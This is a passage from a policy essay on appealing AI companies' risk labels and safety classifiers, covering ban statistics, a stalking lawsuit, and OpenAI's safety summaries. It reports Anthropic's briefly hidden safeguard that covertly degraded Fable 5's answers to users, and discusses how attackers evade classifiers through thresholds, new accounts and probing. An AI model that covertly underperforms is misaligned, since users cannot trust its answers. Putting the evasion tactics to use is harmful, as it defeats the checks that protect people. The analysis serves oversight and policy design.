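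A better classifier does more good than any of these appeals because it prevents 9,000 wrong labels. But a company usually can't cut false positives tenfold without missing more misusers. If the improved classifier caught only half of the misusers, 500 of its labels would be right and 1,000 wrong, and 400 more misusers would go unlabelled than before. The biology update suggests that large improvements are sometimes possible when the original classifier was deliberately crude. A company that has already fixed the easy mistakes will find the next tenfold improvement much harder.

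The reviewer's accuracy matters most to people who worry about attackers. At 90%, the reviewer clears 25 innocent people for every misuser. At 60%, which might be realistic for cases that depend on a letter from an employer, the ratio falls to about four to one. Even 25 to one may not be good enough, depending on what the misusers can do. At 90% accuracy, the 18 misusers who win their appeals join the 100 the classifier missed, so the number of unlabelled misusers rises by 18%. That might be tolerable if they write spam but not if they are trying to make a pathogen. The company could reduce the danger by continuing to check each request from the people it cleared.

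All of this assumes that users can see they have been labelled. If they can't, the 5% falls to roughly zero. At first, users couldn't see Fable 5's safeguards against some work on building advanced AI models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Before that change, a researcher who got a poor answer had no reason to report a false positive. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined these classifiers.

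### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, the most severe penalty, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% |
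| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% |

The percentages are approximate, partly because an appeal in one period may concern a ban from the one before.

The figures cover bans but not milder measures such as warnings and enhanced safety filters. A ban is obvious, and anyone who relied on Claude has a strong reason to appeal, yet there were only three to five appeals for every 100 bans. People given slower answers or a stricter filter would probably appeal even less often.

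Many of the bans may also be unrelated to dangerous requests. Anthropic says it may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, for other breaches of its terms, or because someone created the account in a country where it doesn't offer Claude. If Anthropic gets the country wrong, the user may be able to prove it easily, but that mistake doesn't show how well Anthropic can tell a security tester from an attacker.

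Anthropic doesn't explain why bans rose almost eightfold or why the success rate of appeals more than tripled. The 11% rate is well outside the earlier range. In the second half of 2024, about 4% of appeals succeeded, or 1,500 in total (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic may have made more mistakes in 2026, started to ban more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, or told its reviewers to be more lenient. It also changed the kinds of violation it lists, but too early for that to be the whole explanation. In August 2025, it listed only violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). The next edition added breaches of its terms and of its rules on supported countries (Anthropic, 2026), but only 3% of appeals succeeded in the period that edition covers.

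People who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned, so the 11% success rate of appeals can't be taken as the error rate for all bans. If the people who didn't appeal had been just as likely to win, Anthropic would have overturned about 1.2 million bans instead of 42,000. That is probably far too high an estimate of the wrongful bans, because someone who loses a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal each one. But some people with a good case will have given up or moved to another assistant.

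The same success rate could mean that few or many of the people who appealed were innocent, depending on how often reviewers make each kind of mistake. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, they mistakenly clear 10% of the people who deserved their bans, and an 11% success rate would mean that fewer than 1% of appeals came from innocent people. If reviewers instead clear only 1% of the people who deserved a ban and half of the innocent ones, about one appeal in five would have to come from an innocent person to produce the same 11%. Roughly 39,000 innocent people would then have lost their appeals in six months.

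Anthropic could find out which of these is closer to the truth by having a second team review a random sample of bans, including some that nobody appealed and some that the first team upheld. The 42,000 successful appeals do show that Anthropic reverses many bans after individual review, about 230 a day.

The success rate of appeals also depends on which side has the burden of proof. In the FTC's study of credit reports, nearly four in five people who disputed an item got some change, but credit bureaus have to delete any item they can't verify. Anthropic has no such obligation when it reviews a ban, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that credit bureaus make more mistakes.

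### The Doe lawsuit

In the appeals example, a reviewer mistakenly clears 18 misusers. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that something like this happened with a man who was stalking his former girlfriend, now suing under the name Jane Doe. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers filed in San Francisco in April, alleges that he used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to people she knew.

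According to the complaint, OpenAI deactivated his account around August 28, 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and he appealed at once. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would not consider further appeals. The next day it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologised and restored his access.

The complaint quotes these emails, which the man had copied to Doe, so the evidence for the sequence of events is fairly good. The evidence for what happened inside OpenAI is much weaker. Doe's lawyers say a human member of the safety team restored the man's account despite conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion". But Doe hadn't seen his chat logs when she sued. The titles come from a screenshot he sent her around September 25, four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. The conversations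 may have existed in August, but the screenshot doesn't prove it.

Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds worse than it probably was. The man believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the phrase refers to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea can suffocate a fetus. The complaint supports this reading because it lists a file of his called "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea". A reviewer or classifier that saw only the title could easily have misread it.

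Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know what triggered the "Mass Casualty Weapons" ban. The system may have misread his writing about breathing and suffocation. If so, the reviewer was right that he wasn't trying to build a weapon, even though he was a danger to Doe. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court then found him incompetent to stand trial. According to the complaint, the arrest proves the original ban was correct. The arrest is good evidence that he was dangerous by January, but weak evidence that he had sought a mass-casualty weapon in August.

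An appeal reviewer who checks only whether the label is accurate might correctly remove it but miss other serious warning signs in the account. Reading the whole account would make the reviewer more likely to notice them, but it would also expose a great deal of private material from people like the programmer. A reasonable compromise would be to read more widely only when the original label concerns serious violence.

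If the emails are genuine, OpenAI's reviewers also contradicted each other, first telling the man that his ban was correct and then that it was a mistake, so at least one of those decisions was wrong. One case can't show how often that happens, but it does suggest that OpenAI's claim to have "carefully" reviewed an account is a weak guarantee that the decision was right.

Normally, only the person with the label gives evidence in an appeal. In November 2025, Doe told OpenAI things it would not have learned from the man or his chat logs. According to the complaint, OpenAI's support team called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then never contacted her again. OpenAI has given a different account of when it learned about him. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the company said it suspended the account on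 April 8, 2026, "when it was first informed of the situation". Both statements could be true if by "the situation" OpenAI meant his expected release from custody, which a criminal court had ordered that day.

Doe asked the court to make OpenAI block the man, stop him from opening new accounts, tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT, and preserve his chat logs. OpenAI agreed to block the account but rejected the rest, The Decoder reported. In the latest reported ruling, on April 13, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by April 17. The temporary order did not decide whether the August ban was right or whether OpenAI had been negligent. The man wasn't a party to the case, and the judge didn't hear from him. Volokh thought the order raised serious free-speech concerns, although OpenAI could have suspended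 the account voluntarily without raising them.

### People whom filters flag more often

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the company wrongly labels 10,000 of its 10 million users, or one in a thousand. If 100,000 of the users are security testers and they receive half of the wrong labels, a tester has a 5% chance of a wrong label, while everyone else has about a 0.05% chance.

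Language can produce similar differences. Much of the evidence comes from toxicity filters, which score text for rudeness or offensiveness. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier research that found high false positive rates for African American English, for the mock insults that some queer people use with friends, and for words that name an identity. They warn that a chatbot with such a filter might refuse to explain what queer theory is. Newer classifiers that look for cyberattacks or biological weapons work differently, so the same groups won't necessarily get more misuse labels, but the research is a good reason to check whether they do.

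Labels based on repeated flags can make a small difference between groups much larger. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of one group's messages and 2% of another's, and a company labels anyone with five or more flags in 200 messages. If the mistakes are independent, about 5% of the first group and about 37% of the second will get a wrong label. The twofold difference in false flags becomes a sevenfold difference in wrong labels. A company that tested its filter only on single messages would miss most of this gap.

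Appeals won't necessarily close the gap in error rates between groups, because they help only the people who use them. If the group with more wrong labels is also less likely to appeal, perhaps because the form is in their second language, reviewers will correct a smaller share of that group's wrong labels. A company would have to compare both labels and appeals across groups to notice.

Chien and colleagues tried giving users some control over the filter instead. They recruited 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind, an AI company where several of the researchers worked, and analysed the results for 27. Each volunteer had two conversations about identity with a chatbot. In one, the filter replaced every answer above a fixed toxicity score with a refusal. In the other, it blocked only the highest-scoring answers outright. For answers in the middle range, the volunteer saw the suspect phrase and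 could choose whether to see the answer, and then whether to filter similar phrases in future.

The volunteers chose to see the answer every time, and about two-thirds of the time they chose to relax the filter for later messages. The filter triggered an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 under the fixed limit. The volunteers also rated the chatbot easier to use, giving it an average of 67 out of 100 compared with 59. But they had trouble using the controls to change what the chatbot said, which surprised the researchers. They were also an unusual set of users, because they were employees who had joined internal groups about responsible AI.

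A choice like this suits offensive language because only the person who makes it risks seeing the language. If the programmer could relax the filter on exploit code in the same way, the risk would fall on the owner of any system the code could attack.

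## Whether disclosure helps people evade safety classifiers

AI companies have a reason to limit what labelled users find out, because an attacker who learns why OpenAI labelled one account may be able to avoid a label on the next. A right to contest labels could reveal that a label exists, its category, the evidence for it, the threshold that triggered it, and the result of an appeal. Some of these would help an attacker much more than others. Attackers already learn a good deal without this right, since OpenAI and Anthropic show users when they block many kinds of request. Any argument against the right should therefore count only the help each disclosure would give attackers beyond what they can already learn.

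### What each disclosure adds to a visible block

Suppose an attacker sends 50 requests for exploit code and OpenAI blocks 30 of them. The attacker has 50 yes-or-no answers about what the classifier allows. A notice that the account has a label adds one more, and it comes only after the account has accumulated flags. The attacker learns more from the notice if the label would otherwise take effect without any visible sign.

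Disclosing a risk label's category would tell someone who has spent the week asking for exploit code almost nothing new. An attacker working on two projects would learn more, since a "biology" label would show which one the company had noticed. Developers already receive a reason with a category when Anthropic's classifiers block a single request to Claude Fable 5 through the API, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

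Disclosing the evidence behind a label is riskier. Some flags have no visible effect, so a full list of flagged requests would show an attacker which of their successful requests had looked suspicious and which hadn't. OpenAI could avoid most of this risk by listing only the requests it had visibly blocked or delayed. That would be enough for many security testers, but not for a user who saw no blocks or delays before getting a warning email.

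Disclosing an exact threshold would probably help an attacker most. If OpenAI announced that it labels accounts after 12 flags in a week, a patient attacker could stop at 11. A programmer testing an employer's login system would gain much less, because the employer decides how many tests the system needs.

The result of one appeal reveals little, but someone who files many can learn which stories reviewers accept. Giving reasons for a refusal makes this easier, but honest users also need those reasons to send better evidence.

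### How people respond to a known threshold

Computer scientists who work on strategic classification study classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, including the effects of publishing a threshold. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly on the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books nobody reads, and the number no longer predicts success.

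Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant can then change the features that Jury will see, but each change lowers Contestant's payoff. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so it changes its features only if that turns a rejection into an acceptance and lowers its payoff by less than 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

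Suppose an AI company gives every account a risk score between 0 and 1 and labels those above 0.7. Escaping the label is worth 2 units of effort to a user, and lowering a score by 0.1 takes 1 unit. A user at 0.8 gains by spending 1 unit to reach 0.7. A user at 0.9 would need 2 units and only break even. So anyone who starts at 0.9 or lower can escape the label without losing out, and the company labels only the accounts that started above 0.9.

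The company could respond by lowering the line to 0.5. Now only users who start below 0.7 can afford to escape, so the company ends up labelling the accounts it wanted to label in the first place. But honest users between 0.5 and 0.7, who never needed to change anything before, have to pay to stay unlabelled. The last column of this table assumes there are 1,000 of them, spread evenly:

| Line | Who escapes by lowering their score | Who keeps the label | Cost to a user at 0.6 | Total cost to the 1,000 honest users |
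|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Accounts from 0.7 to 0.9 | Accounts above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Accounts from 0.6 to 0.8 | Accounts above 0.8 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.5 | Accounts from 0.5 to 0.7 | Accounts above 0.7 | 1 | 1,000 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden, meaning the average cost of getting a good result for people who deserve one. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, a company always increases this burden when it makes its classifier more accurate by guarding against gaming. They argue that the right line will often lie between the two extremes, as 0.6 does in the table. They also suggest tightening the line gradually, because people need time to learn how a classifier works.

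The burden also tends to fall unevenly. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their loans, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. A lender that raised its cut-off to guard against gaming would therefore increase the burden more for creditworthy black borrowers than for creditworthy white ones.

Changing is also harder for some people. The programmer can lower a cybersecurity score only by doing less of the job, so suppose this means a loss of 40 per unit instead of 10. Going from a score of 0.6 to the new line of 0.5 would then mean a loss of 4, twice what avoiding the label is worth. The programmer would keep testing and get a label that they would not have gotten under the old line of 0.7.

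### When secrecy makes a classifier less accurate

Hardt and colleagues doubted that a company could prevent evasion by keeping its classifier's rules secret. They wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can often work out the rules from the results, though they accepted that some classifiers may need it. In Germany, people donated their own credit data to a public project that tried to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, the country's secret credit-scoring algorithm.

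Keeping the line secret can also cause honest users to be labeled because they don't know how far to lower their scores. Suppose the company lowers its line to 0.5 because it expects everyone to respond, but doesn't tell anyone where the line is. An honest user at 0.6 guesses that it is at 0.55, spends 0.5 units of effort to get there, and gets the label anyway. If the company had published the line, this user would have spent 1 unit and avoided the label.

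*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as a classifier's error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. Secrecy can raise or lower the error rate, but Ghalme and colleagues prove that it must raise it if the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the error rate of the public version.

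Suppose the public version is wrong about 5% of people, and the secret version gives a different result for 12%. At most 5% can be corrections, because the public version made only that many mistakes. The other 7% or more must be new mistakes, so the secret version is less accurate.

Ghalme and colleagues tested the idea on 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending site. They simulated applicants who saw how the lender had treated a sample of other people, guessed the rule, and changed their own details to fit. Secrecy raised the error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants saw only a few examples, and by about four when they saw 4,096. With small samples, the lender refused roughly half of the deserving applicants whom a public rule would have approved. Applicants with few contacts on the site fared worse because they had fewer examples to learn from.

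These responses were simulated, and the lender had deliberately hardened its rule against gaming. Secrecy may well help a company that keeps its threshold at 0.7. A dangerous user scoring 0.8 might guess that the threshold is 0.75, lower their score to that and still get the label, while honest users below 0.7 don't need to do anything. The effect of secrecy therefore depends largely on who would have used the information. Hiding the threshold protects people if most of those users are attackers, but does harm if most are honest.

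### Harmful, harmless and useful gaming

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as deliberately changing what an algorithm measures without changing the quality it is meant to estimate. If a health insurer rewards customers for the steps on their fitness trackers, a customer who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming, while one who takes up running is not. They use the word neutrally, because people game systems for reasons that range from parasitic to noble.

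Gaming a classifier is harmful when an attacker disguises a request to get exploit code, but a novelist who avoids the word "poison" to keep a conversation on the better model harms nobody. Gaming can even make labels more accurate. If a harmless programmer learns to mention an employer's permission, the classifier may stop raising false flags, though an attacker can claim permission too.

Bambauer and Zarsky weigh gaming against four values: people's control over how others judge them, accuracy, fairness between groups, and avoiding wasted effort on both sides. A right to contest risk labels would probably give people more control. Its effect on fairness is harder to predict, because gaming takes time, information and sometimes a willingness to lie, and attackers are more likely than programmers to have these.

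Their example of drug couriers shows how secrecy can favour the guilty. US police have looked for signs such as a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. An innocent driver doesn't know that these look suspicious, but a large drug ring learns it from its own arrests. The police also can't keep their reasons entirely secret, since they must document and explain every arrest and most searches. They can instead rely on signs that couriers find hard to change, for example by using dogs to smell the drugs or patrolling bridges that couriers have to cross.

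Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even when companies disclose a lot. They consider, among other factors, how closely an algorithm's measurements track what it is meant to assess and how easily people can alter those measurements.

By those tests, a classifier that reads requests and answers should be harder to game than an account label. Working exploit code has to contain the exploit, and an attacker who waters down a request may get a useless answer. Hardt and colleagues tested a similar idea on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that spammers lose revenue when they change a message, since spam without its link earns nothing. A classifier built on that assumption did better than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the assumed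 losses were partly wrong.

An account label depends on the account's history, which a user can easily escape by opening a new account. A company worried about evasion should therefore put more of its effort into checking what the model is about to produce, which it can do whether or not the user knows about the label.

### What the models get wrong about attackers

In the worked example, escaping the label is worth 2 to everyone. A criminal who expects a large ransom might value it at 50, enough to justify lowering their score by five points on a scale that is only one point long. No threshold would label that person, whether the company published it or not. The threshold matters more for people with weaker motives, such as a teenager curious about breaking into a school network.

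The models also assume that a bigger change in score takes more effort. Milli and colleagues base this assumption on lending, where becoming a better credit risk takes work. But someone can lower a risk score from 0.9 to roughly zero with almost no effort by opening a new account. Making new accounts harder to get would prevent more of this evasion than keeping the threshold secret.

The basic game also gives each person only one move. Real attackers can try again after every refusal, so keeping a threshold secret tends to become less effective over time. The people who try once, get a poor answer and give up are honest users.

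Another assumption is that honest people know they are being judged and adjust their behavior. That is realistic for loans, since applicants know that lenders check their credit, but few people who ask an AI assistant to fix their code think about a risk score. This weakens the case against secrecy, because Ghalme and colleagues' result depends on honest people who would adjust correctly if they knew the rule.

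Finally, the models usually weight every mistake equally, although missing one attacker may do more damage than wrongly labeling thousands of harmless users as risky. Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate, but not that it makes the public less safe.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

The best real-world test of a secret safeguard lasted about two days. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its cybersecurity and biology safeguards visibly switched users to a weaker model. If users asked for help building the most advanced AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse without telling them.

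Anthropic disclosed this in the 319-page system card it published with the model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage listed possible ways to weaken the answers, including changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and making small adjustments to the model itself. Anthropic's examples of the affected work included designing AI chips and building systems that train large models across many computers. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

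Anthropic restricted this work because it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it thought a classifier would stop the people most willing to break that rule. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that a spokesperson later also cited national security, saying Anthropic didn't want Claude to help adversaries of the United States improve their chips.

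Anthropic disclosed its reason for hiding the restriction only afterwards, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

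The risk of evasion is a serious argument for hiding blocks from users. If users can see every block, some will look for requests that fall just outside the blocked area, so the company has to block a wider area as a precaution. Hiding the blocks lets the company leave out that extra area, so fewer harmless requests get caught. If this is right, secrecy benefits most honest users, including those who would demand to know about the blocks.

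But the safeguard was only partly secret, because the system card disclosed that it existed and roughly which topics it covered. A rival company with expert staff would have had good reason to read that section and to distrust Fable 5's advice on chip design. A student who hadn't read it might have blamed their own code when the model's advice failed. Even the users behind the other 99.97% of traffic couldn't be sure whether a poor answer about machine learning was an ordinary error or the result of the safeguard.

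Researchers began to object within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led an Anthropic project to develop an AI scientist, complained that it would hurt people using AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

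Some critics objected to the restriction itself as well as its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while holding others back, which notifying users does not change. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued instead that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction and that its only serious mistake was hiding it.

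Anthropic reversed the policy on June 10, the day after the release. It apologised and promised that every flagged request would visibly switch to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. The next day it rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and recorded the change in a log at the front. In the new text, Anthropic explains that it prioritised the "robustness and coverage" of its classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and would work on their precision afterwards.

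Nobody has published figures on how visibility affected false positives or evasion. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because Anthropic suspended the whole model from June 12 until July 1.

The later evidence is mildly encouraging for supporters of disclosure. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists frontier AI development among the three categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. So the visible safeguard apparently did not need to block many harmless requests, compared with the safeguards for other categories. The visible safeguard may still have more false positives than the hidden one did, or miss more of the requests it is meant to stop.

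The cybersecurity safeguard, which was visible from the start, better supports Anthropic's worry about probing. Amazon researchers soon found a way past it, and the classifier Anthropic trained in response flagged more harmless coding requests. But the researchers' report let Anthropic close the gap. Anthropic has since invited outside security researchers to report other ways around the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5. This work is easier when researchers can see whether a safeguard has stopped them.

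The hidden safeguard judged individual requests, so it was not a risk label, which applies to a person. A notice about a label tells an attacker less than a notice for every blocked request, because it gives one result for a whole series of requests instead of a new result each time. If Anthropic can safely notify users about every blocked request, it can probably safely notify them about labels too. A hidden label could also do more harm than the hidden safeguard, because it could weaken answers to a programmer's harmless requests as well as the ones that led to the label.

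### Ways to limit what leaks

A company can reveal only the category, and Anthropic's API refusals suggest this has little downside. If a user, like the recruiter with the résumés, can't work out from the category what went wrong, a reviewer could ask them about the flagged document by name. The company would then reveal one piece of evidence to one person instead of giving everyone a full list.

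Companies can also make an exact threshold less useful to attackers by changing it. Bambauer and Zarsky list frequent changes and some randomness among the ways to discourage gaming. If OpenAI's threshold moved between 8 and 16 flags a week, an attacker who had heard that it was about 12 could still reach it with 10. But two users with identical records could then get different treatment, which is hard to defend in an appeal.

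Delaying notice slows down anyone who learns by trial and error. If OpenAI announced silent labels once a week, an attacker would have to wait up to a week for each result. But some restrictions last only seven days, so a late notice could reach the programmer after the restriction had ended. Delay makes sense when a label only increases monitoring, because the user loses nothing by waiting, but it makes little sense once answers have visibly slowed down. Banks are similarly banned from telling customers about reports to the government, to avoid alerting suspects.

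A cap on appeals stops people from testing one story after another only if it applies to each person. With a limit of two appeals per account, someone with 500 accounts could still file 1,000 appeals.

A company could charge for attempts instead. Anthropic already bills API customers for some requests that it refuses before giving any answer, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this only for biology, frontier AI development and attempts to copy the model's abilities, the three categories with the fewest false positives. Honest users whose requests are refused by mistake are still billed. A small deposit on each appeal, returned to anyone who wins or has a reasonable case, would also discourage mass filing, but it would be harder on a student than on a criminal gang.

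Tying appeals to a verified identity does the most to discourage evasion, because it gives the user something to lose. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that earlier models let a company respond to lies only by changing its classifier, when in practice it can also check what people claim. In one of their examples, earning a real credential costs a loan applicant 0.6 and lying about assets costs 0.2. If the lender catches 5% of lies, the risk of being caught raises the cost of lying to 0.3, which is still less than the cost of the credential. If it catches 40%, lying costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

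The same reasoning applies to a forged letter of permission. Suppose that, on a single scale, the effort of forging the letter is a loss of 0.5 and winning the appeal is a gain of 2. Someone with a throwaway account loses nothing more if caught, so OpenAI would have to catch 75% of forgeries to remove the expected gain. If the person has proved their identity and would also lose future access worth 8, catching 15% is enough. OpenAI could then tell verified users more about their labels and check fewer of their letters. It would still need another route for people who lack the right papers or don't want to hand them over.

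Checks can be wrong, so more checking isn't always better. If the programmer's employer has a new receptionist who has never heard of the security test, a genuine letter could look like a forgery. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that society does best when the company checks just enough to remove the incentive to lie, since further checks mostly add false accusations. They also find that a company that isn't harmed by false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks, while someone who takes the harm to honest people into account will prefer milder penalties and more checks. OpenAI might save money by banning for life the few people whose letters it can't confirm, but the programmer would be much better off if it made a second phone call.

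## Labels about distress and self-harm

The argument for keeping risk labels secret is that a user who may want to attack someone could learn to evade them. This argument is weaker for self-harm labels, because they usually exist to protect the labelled user and few of these users try to evade them. But the record behind a self-harm label is far more intimate than a list of coding requests, and reading it might hurt someone who is already struggling.

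Suppose a teacher tells ChatGPT in March that life has felt pointless since a divorce. In April, in a new conversation, the teacher asks about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Most people who ask this want to treat ordinary pain, so ChatGPT would normally just answer. With a record of the March conversation, it could respond more carefully, perhaps by asking how the teacher is and suggesting a crisis line.

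People tell AI assistants things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death but hid them from her therapist, parents and best friend. A system that linked such conversations might detect a danger that no person could see. But someone in her position might say less if they knew the assistant was keeping notes.

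### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had begun to keep "safety summaries". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as "short, factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context", which makes them a kind of risk label.

A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long to keep using the note. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long, and it hasn't published an example of one.

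The company may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity. The programmer could then have a written summary on file as well as a count of flags.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations that imitated high-risk situations and counted how often it gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
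|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, using GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row tests whether ChatGPT can use information from an earlier conversation. Even there, the notes may not explain all of the improvement, because OpenAI also trained the model to use such context more carefully.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. If ChatGPT responded safely in 50 of 100 self-harm tests before the change, a 39% improvement could mean about 70 safe responses afterward, or 89 if OpenAI meant percentage points. If it started at 20, the result could be about 28 or 59.

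These tests also can't show how often OpenAI writes a note about someone who is in no danger, because the conversations were all meant to be risky. A response that OpenAI considers safe may not help the person who reads it.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored the notes themselves an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that about a third of the notes were perfect and the rest had small flaws (scores of 5 and 4), or that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect (scores of 1 and 5). A small mistake about the date of the divorce would hardly matter, but confusing the teacher with a suicidal brother would make the note wrong about its main point.

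OpenAI also compared ordinary conversations with and without the notes and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is good evidence that the notes don't make ChatGPT worse for most people. It is weaker evidence about the few users with a mistaken note, because if one user in 1,000 had one, even a large effect on those users would barely change the average.

Outside tests of a related feature, parent alerts, were less encouraging. OpenAI may alert parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputed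 the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Alerts and safety summaries are separate features, so these results don't show that the summaries miss as much, but they are a reason for outsiders to test the summaries too.

### What users can see or change

OpenAI does not state whether users can see, correct or delete their safety summaries. By contrast, users can read a summary of what ChatGPT's ordinary memory holds, type in a correction and delete entries, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. This memory stores facts such as a preference for vegetarian recipes. But the summary may leave things out, and turning memory off does not stop ChatGPT from using earlier conversations for safety.

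OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* warns that even in a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history, ChatGPT may still use safety-relevant information from earlier conversations. This applies even if the user has chosen to leave the chat unpersonalised.

The teacher could ask OpenAI for a copy of their data. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says the copy will include the chat history and "other relevant account data", which may or may not include the notes. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists about 1.63 million requests for data in 2024, of which the company denied 534. But it counts partly completed requests as completed, and safety summaries did not exist in 2024.

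Deleting the March conversation might not delete the note either. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons, but it doesn't explain what happens to a summary based on a deleted chat.

Microsoft once kept a similar record in memory profiles that it planned to let users see and edit. It hid the profiles after people objected to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", according to Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's search engine Bing (quoted in Willison, 2025). This ended the complaints but left any mistakes in place. Users might have objected less to a note of something they had actually said.

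### A patient's right to the record

Medicine has faced the same worry about upsetting people. In the United States, the main rules come from the health privacy law HIPAA, which covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but almost certainly not an ordinary ChatGPT account. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access of individuals to protected health information* (2010) gives patients a right to inspect and copy the records these organisations hold about them, without having to give a reason.

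Psychotherapy notes are an exception. DRC's *Access to Health Records*, a guide for patients in California, defines them as notes that a mental health professional makes about a counselling session and keeps apart from the rest of the record. A therapist might use them to jot down a half-formed theory about a patient's childhood. The diagnosis, medication and treatment plan belong in the main record, which the patient can normally see.

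A safety summary is more like the main record than like the therapist's private notes. Those notes mostly help the therapist think, whereas a safety summary is meant for ChatGPT to act on in later conversations. A warning in a hospital file that a patient may be suicidal serves a similar purpose.

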